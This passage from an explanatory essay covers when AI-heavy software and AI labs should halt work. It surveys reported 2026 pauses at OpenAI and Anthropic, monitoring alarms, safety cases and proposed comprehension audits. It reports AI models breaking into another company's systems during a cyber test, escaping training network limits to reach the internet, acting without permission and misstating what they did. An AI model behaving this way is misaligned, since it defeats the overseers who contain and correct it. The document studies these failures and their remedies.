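The drawback of the stricter mark is that a team that has recovered to exactly 80% will fail 41% of the time. It is better for such a team to restart with fewer changes and more time for each than to keep taking the test. Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely, so a team that fails should have to change something before it tries again.

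A good result may overstate how well the reviewers usually perform, because they know that a halt is on and that everyone is waiting for the score. The first ordinary weekly test after the restart is better evidence, and it would be sensible to accept only 80 changes a day until that result is in. If that test produces a warning, the product manager should not be allowed to waive it.

The officer then writes down the decision, including what evidence would make her stop the process again. She should restart it only if she can say what has changed since the halt.

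### Drills and halts in name only

The team would have found its unconnected spreadsheet if it had run one drill. In a useful drill, the officer gives the software false load figures for two days and checks that it stops merging. She then has a reviewer approve a harmless change, such as a corrected spelling in a comment, and confirms that it doesn't go live. She also runs one invented emergency through the fallback and records how long each step took. Every second drill falls on a day when her deputy is in charge.

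A halt can also exist on paper while the work carries on. Most of the signs are visible in ordinary logs:

- Changes keep going live during the halt, often because the software had scheduled them beforehand.
- The team used to have three urgent changes a week and now has exactly ten every day.
- People act on drafts that nobody has approved. A loan officer tells an applicant "informally" what the AI recommended.
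- Another team starts submitting the halted team's work through its own queue.
- A manager announces the restart date on the day of the halt, or no delivery date moves even though the halt will last for weeks.
- The recheck finishes far too early. If ten reviewers got through 1,650 changes in three days, at four hours a day each, they spent under four and a half minutes on each change.
- Someone lowers the pass mark or removes difficult faults while the test is under way.
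- The date on the restart record is later than the first new change to go live.

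## What AI developers halted in 2026 and on what evidence

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both halted major work in 2026. AI writes most of the new code at both companies, so they face the software team's problem on a far larger scale. Their halts show what kind of evidence can lead a company to stop work despite a strong commercial reason to continue.

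### What stopped and how it restarted

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that the company paused employees' access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these failures. The company turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. It found that improving on the new tests led to safer behavior in actual use, which suggests that the tests were valid, though the company checked this itself.

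The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and whatever scored well is strengthened) on the latest models it meant to release. It cited the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. It restarted once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*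 (2026).

In September, an OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI had blocked internet access during training. Singh dates the incident to September 2, but IT之家's date of September 20 fits an 11-day halt ending on October 1 much better.

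OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as normal business because the model wouldn't have served users well. He has a point, since withholding one model is closer to rejecting a bad code change than to halting the process that produced it, and OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

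Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it operates) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay.

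| What stopped | Who decided | Evidence | Basis for restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-task model, reported in July | OpenAI | Failures in use that earlier tests had missed | New tests and monitoring, with limited access at first |
| Research runs with code execution or internet tools, July | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in | A check of each workload under tighter controls |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, two weeks, reported in August | OpenAI | The break-in, and early tests of Astra | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
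| The largest planned training run, until August 28 | OpenAI | The same | Smaller runs first, validated safeguards, more evidence of alignment |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | A model in training reached the internet | Extra safeguards and no internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Worse results on tests of honesty and staying within permission | None for this model |
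| Pretraining of the next model, November to January | Anthropic | No incident; the company raised its own standard | Better security and alignment, as Anthropic judges them |

In every case, the company itself decided to halt. OpenAI's August and September posts use "we" throughout and don't name anyone who called or ended a halt.

The restart conditions are also vague. In August OpenAI said its largest run would wait for more evidence of alignment, but it did not say how much. *Path to Astra* reports that in a simulation modeled on the break-in, an older model without its production safeguards tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is useful evidence, but without a published pass mark, outsiders could not tell whether it was enough. A single number would be hard to choose for something as varied as computer security, but OpenAI could have named the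 tests in advance.

METR and Redwood Research, independent AI safety evaluators, said on October 22 that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. If they found them after October 1, training had restarted while the barriers around it were still vulnerable. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's own models, when set to attack these barriers, also found new routes to the internet.

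Anthropic's delay is harder to check, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Some delay is believable, as the same critic accepts, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

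### Whether failed human review stopped anything

No developer attributed these halts to a finding that people could no longer check the AI's work. OpenAI acted on incidents and model tests, and Anthropic acted as a precaution. The July halt comes closest, because OpenAI learned that a safeguard had missed failures. But that safeguard was a set of tests, not human review, and OpenAI learned this only after the model had misbehaved.

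Some staff had already described the sort of problem that would trigger the software team's clause. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realizes "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code now. Another OpenAI researcher said staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced. Three remarks can't show how common this is, and both companies have automated checks that may catch what people miss. The remarks are still a good reason to run a seeded test, which would cost far less than any of the halts in the table.

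Under one of OpenAI's new rules, work should stop when people can't check alarms quickly enough. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't do so conclusively, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Suppose one team needs 20 minutes to check each alarm, and three runs raise alarms at the same moment. The team would clear the first in time but wouldn't clear the second until minute 40, so the second and third runs should stop at minute 30.

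This is a limiting condition on human review, but it covers only what the monitor flags, so a badly understood change that raises no alarm goes through. The teams may also feel pressure to call an alarm false when time is limited. In September, OpenAI proposed going further by automatically pausing a run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, as IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. An automatic pause helps if the person on call is asleep, but it helps less if she is overloaded, because she can acknowledge an alarm in a moment without having time to investigate it.

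OpenAI has also made stopping faster. IT之家 describes a central control that can cut off further model output from research work within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't need to build their own off switches.

### Figures on AI-written code, but no limit

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish a good deal about how much they rely on AI. In the figures Bodkin and colleagues collected, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, and OpenAI's president put his company's share at 80%. Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code and that engineers approved it.

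Anthropic also rates how much of its research AI carries out. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of it, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can do all three without understanding the result. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described a next step in which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and people look only at exceptions, and he wrote in July that Anthropic was moving toward it.

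According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold on these measures at which work would slow or stop. One reason is that a sensible threshold is hard to find. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which participants doubted that anyone could define useful red lines for automated research. One participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the risk it stands for.

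The share of AI-written code would be a poor trigger for stopping work. A team whose AI writes 95% of its code, and whose reviewers catch 90% of serious faults, is better off than one with 40% AI-written code and a catch rate of 30%. More seriously, no leading AI company publishes a measure of whether its staff understand what the AI produced. The closest measure is how often people intervene in an agent's work, which OpenAI and Anthropic report, but a person may intervene only because the program crashed.

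Two proposals from late 2026 come closer to a limit. In one, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. The wait also ends after 14 days whether or not anyone understands the new model by then.

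OpenAI wants common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December 1. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models, because OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models improve. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

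### What the companies have promised in writing

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic, which Amodei runs, had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that Anthropic rolled back this promise in February 2026, in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0).

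The case for the change is that stopping alone may not make anyone safer. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an illustrative example in which powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does, so stopping while the rival continues makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is coherent, but the conclusion depends entirely on the numbers, and the company that wants to continue is the one estimating them. The argument also makes the decision to stop depend on what competitors are doing, which a reviewer inside the company can't observe or change.

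OpenAI had a more specific rule when Astra's test results arrived. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards for a system at the Critical level while it is still in development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at that level. It extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and a significant number of workloads remained paused until they met the stricter security standard. Of all the halts in 2026, this one most resembles a nuclear limiting condition, because OpenAI had written the condition sixteen months earlier and work stopped where the safeguard was missing.

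OpenAI has also stated more broadly that it will slow or stop systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard if proceeding would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". Without a definition of "unacceptable", it would be difficult to show that OpenAI had broken this promise.

OpenAI's September 28 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an organized argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence, of the kind other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet match those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody predicted.

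Several senior leaders would review each safety case, including the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them could veto the run, so it would need everyone's consent. This follows the principle that many people should be able to stop work and few should be able to restart it. The guidelines would also make the executives in charge of a run answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews. However, all these people work for the company, and those in charge of research have schedules to meet.

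The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's use by employees or customers. By November 18 OpenAI had broadened its approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it advances from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation may oversee them. A stop rule should use "must" here, because otherwise the most important reviews could be skipped.

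In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that work on risks could keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to comparing them to bank examiners, because banks take examiners seriously only when the government can impose heavy penalties, and an evaluator such as METR can't. Amodei's second essay partly answers him by proposing that regulators be able to block training, internal use and commercial release. Until a law grants that power, an evaluator who finds a failed review can report it but can't stop the work.

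### Comprehension audits

Neither company has asked its embedded evaluators to test whether staff understand the AI's work. Bodkin and colleagues propose that the evaluators do this through "comprehension audits."

An audit examines one contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model trains. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes by hundreds of agents. The people who directed the work and accepted its results have to explain it, even if they wrote little or none of it. Two or more auditors study the code, results and decision records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to learn what they should already know. The meeting might last 90 minutes and resembles the oral defense of a thesis. Staff may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or to answer questions.

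How much they have to know depends on the subject:

- They need a thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves, and why they made the decisions they did.
- They need good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of the results.
- They don't have to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, beyond what the field generally knows.

The last rule addresses the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody in the group can answer each important question. If the expert on an important system has left, the remaining team gets about two months to rebuild that knowledge before it may continue extending the system.

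| Result | When auditors give it | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody could answer adequately on every important point | It continues |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important part, or one left by a departed colleague | A manager has to close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | One critical gap, or a pattern of gaps in an important part | Development of it stops, and so does every release that depends on it, including internal ones, until auditors verify the remedy |
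| Unable to assess | The meeting didn't take place in time | The same hold, until it does |

Treating a missed audit like a failed one removes the incentive to postpone. A team can appeal to a review board, but the hold stays in force during the appeal, just as a withdrawal order does while a mine operator challenges it. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study. After repeated failures, a unit loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals should face no discipline or loss of standing, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

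### What a sample of audits can detect

Auditors can examine only a fraction of the work. If a share f of all contributions would fail and auditors pick n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 25% and n = 17, this is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or 99%. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for other cases.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
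|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore almost certainly reveal that a company had lost track of 25% of its work, but they would be much less useful for judging how bad the problem was. Even if only 5% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits would find at least one failure 58% of the time. A quarter without failures is also weak reassurance, because all 17 contributions would pass about 5% of the time even if 16% of all contributions would fail. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but one overworked team might produce most of them. Auditors can improve their chances of finding failures by adding contributions that look suspicious, for example because nobody commented on the code. They should report those results separately from the random sample.

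An audit tests whether people understand the work, while seeded faults test whether they catch errors. A researcher may understand an experiment well and still have overlooked an error in it, and Bodkin and colleagues don't count mistakes of scientific judgment as failures of understanding. A reviewer can also spot planted errors in a system whose purpose she couldn't explain. A company that relies on human review therefore needs both tests.

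### Cost, gaming and competitive pressure

No company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits in which a failure wouldn't halt any work. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting onboarding and arranging access. A company that can halt its most advanced training for 11 days can easily spare this time. Finding the auditors would be harder, because they must know as much as the people they question and few organizations do this work. Once the results were binding, the greatest burden would be the delay after a failure, which the pilot wouldn't measure.

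Teams could try to cheat by cramming or rehearsing answers that an AI wrote. The short notice, the unaided meeting and the follow-up questions should make this difficult. In one of the paper's two fictional cases, a team explains its overall design adequately but fails on a follow-up question. In the other, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it can explain exactly what it put off. Some teams will still cheat successfully, but even if half of those that should fail did so, the 17 audits would have a 90% chance of catching at least one of the rest. Cheating does more damage to individual results, since a contribution that nobody understands could be recorded as a pass.

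The auditors are a likelier weak point than the teams. They may depend on the company for income or access, so Bodkin and colleagues prefer mandatory audits by firms that the company doesn't choose. They also admit that a pilot with no failures could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit doesn't detect ignorance. The pilot could distinguish between these by adapting the idea of a seeded fault. Without the auditors knowing, a few volunteers would defend a contribution they had never worked on, after the same short notice as everyone else. If the volunteers passed, the audit would need to change before anyone relied on it.

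The hardest objection is that a company could agree to audits and then weaken them when a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic's changed pledge shows that companies can go back on written promises. Bodkin and colleagues reply that independent auditors and published results would expose any weakening, that leaders have their own reasons to avoid losing control of their research, and that both companies have already accepted embedded evaluators. They consider an outside mandate the strongest protection.

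The halts of 2026 support part of this reply, since OpenAI and Anthropic accepted expensive delays. However, OpenAI had an incident or a bad test result to point to each time, and Anthropic chose when to halt. If a team failed a comprehension audit, the model would be performing well, a release would be due, and the only evidence for a halt would be that the team couldn't explain its own work. Companies seem unlikely to keep acting on voluntary audits for long under those conditions. The proposal also makes engineering and research leaders responsible for enforcing the hold, although they would often be the ones waiting to release. The software team's clause gives that job to an officer with no delivery deadline, and an AI company could do the same.
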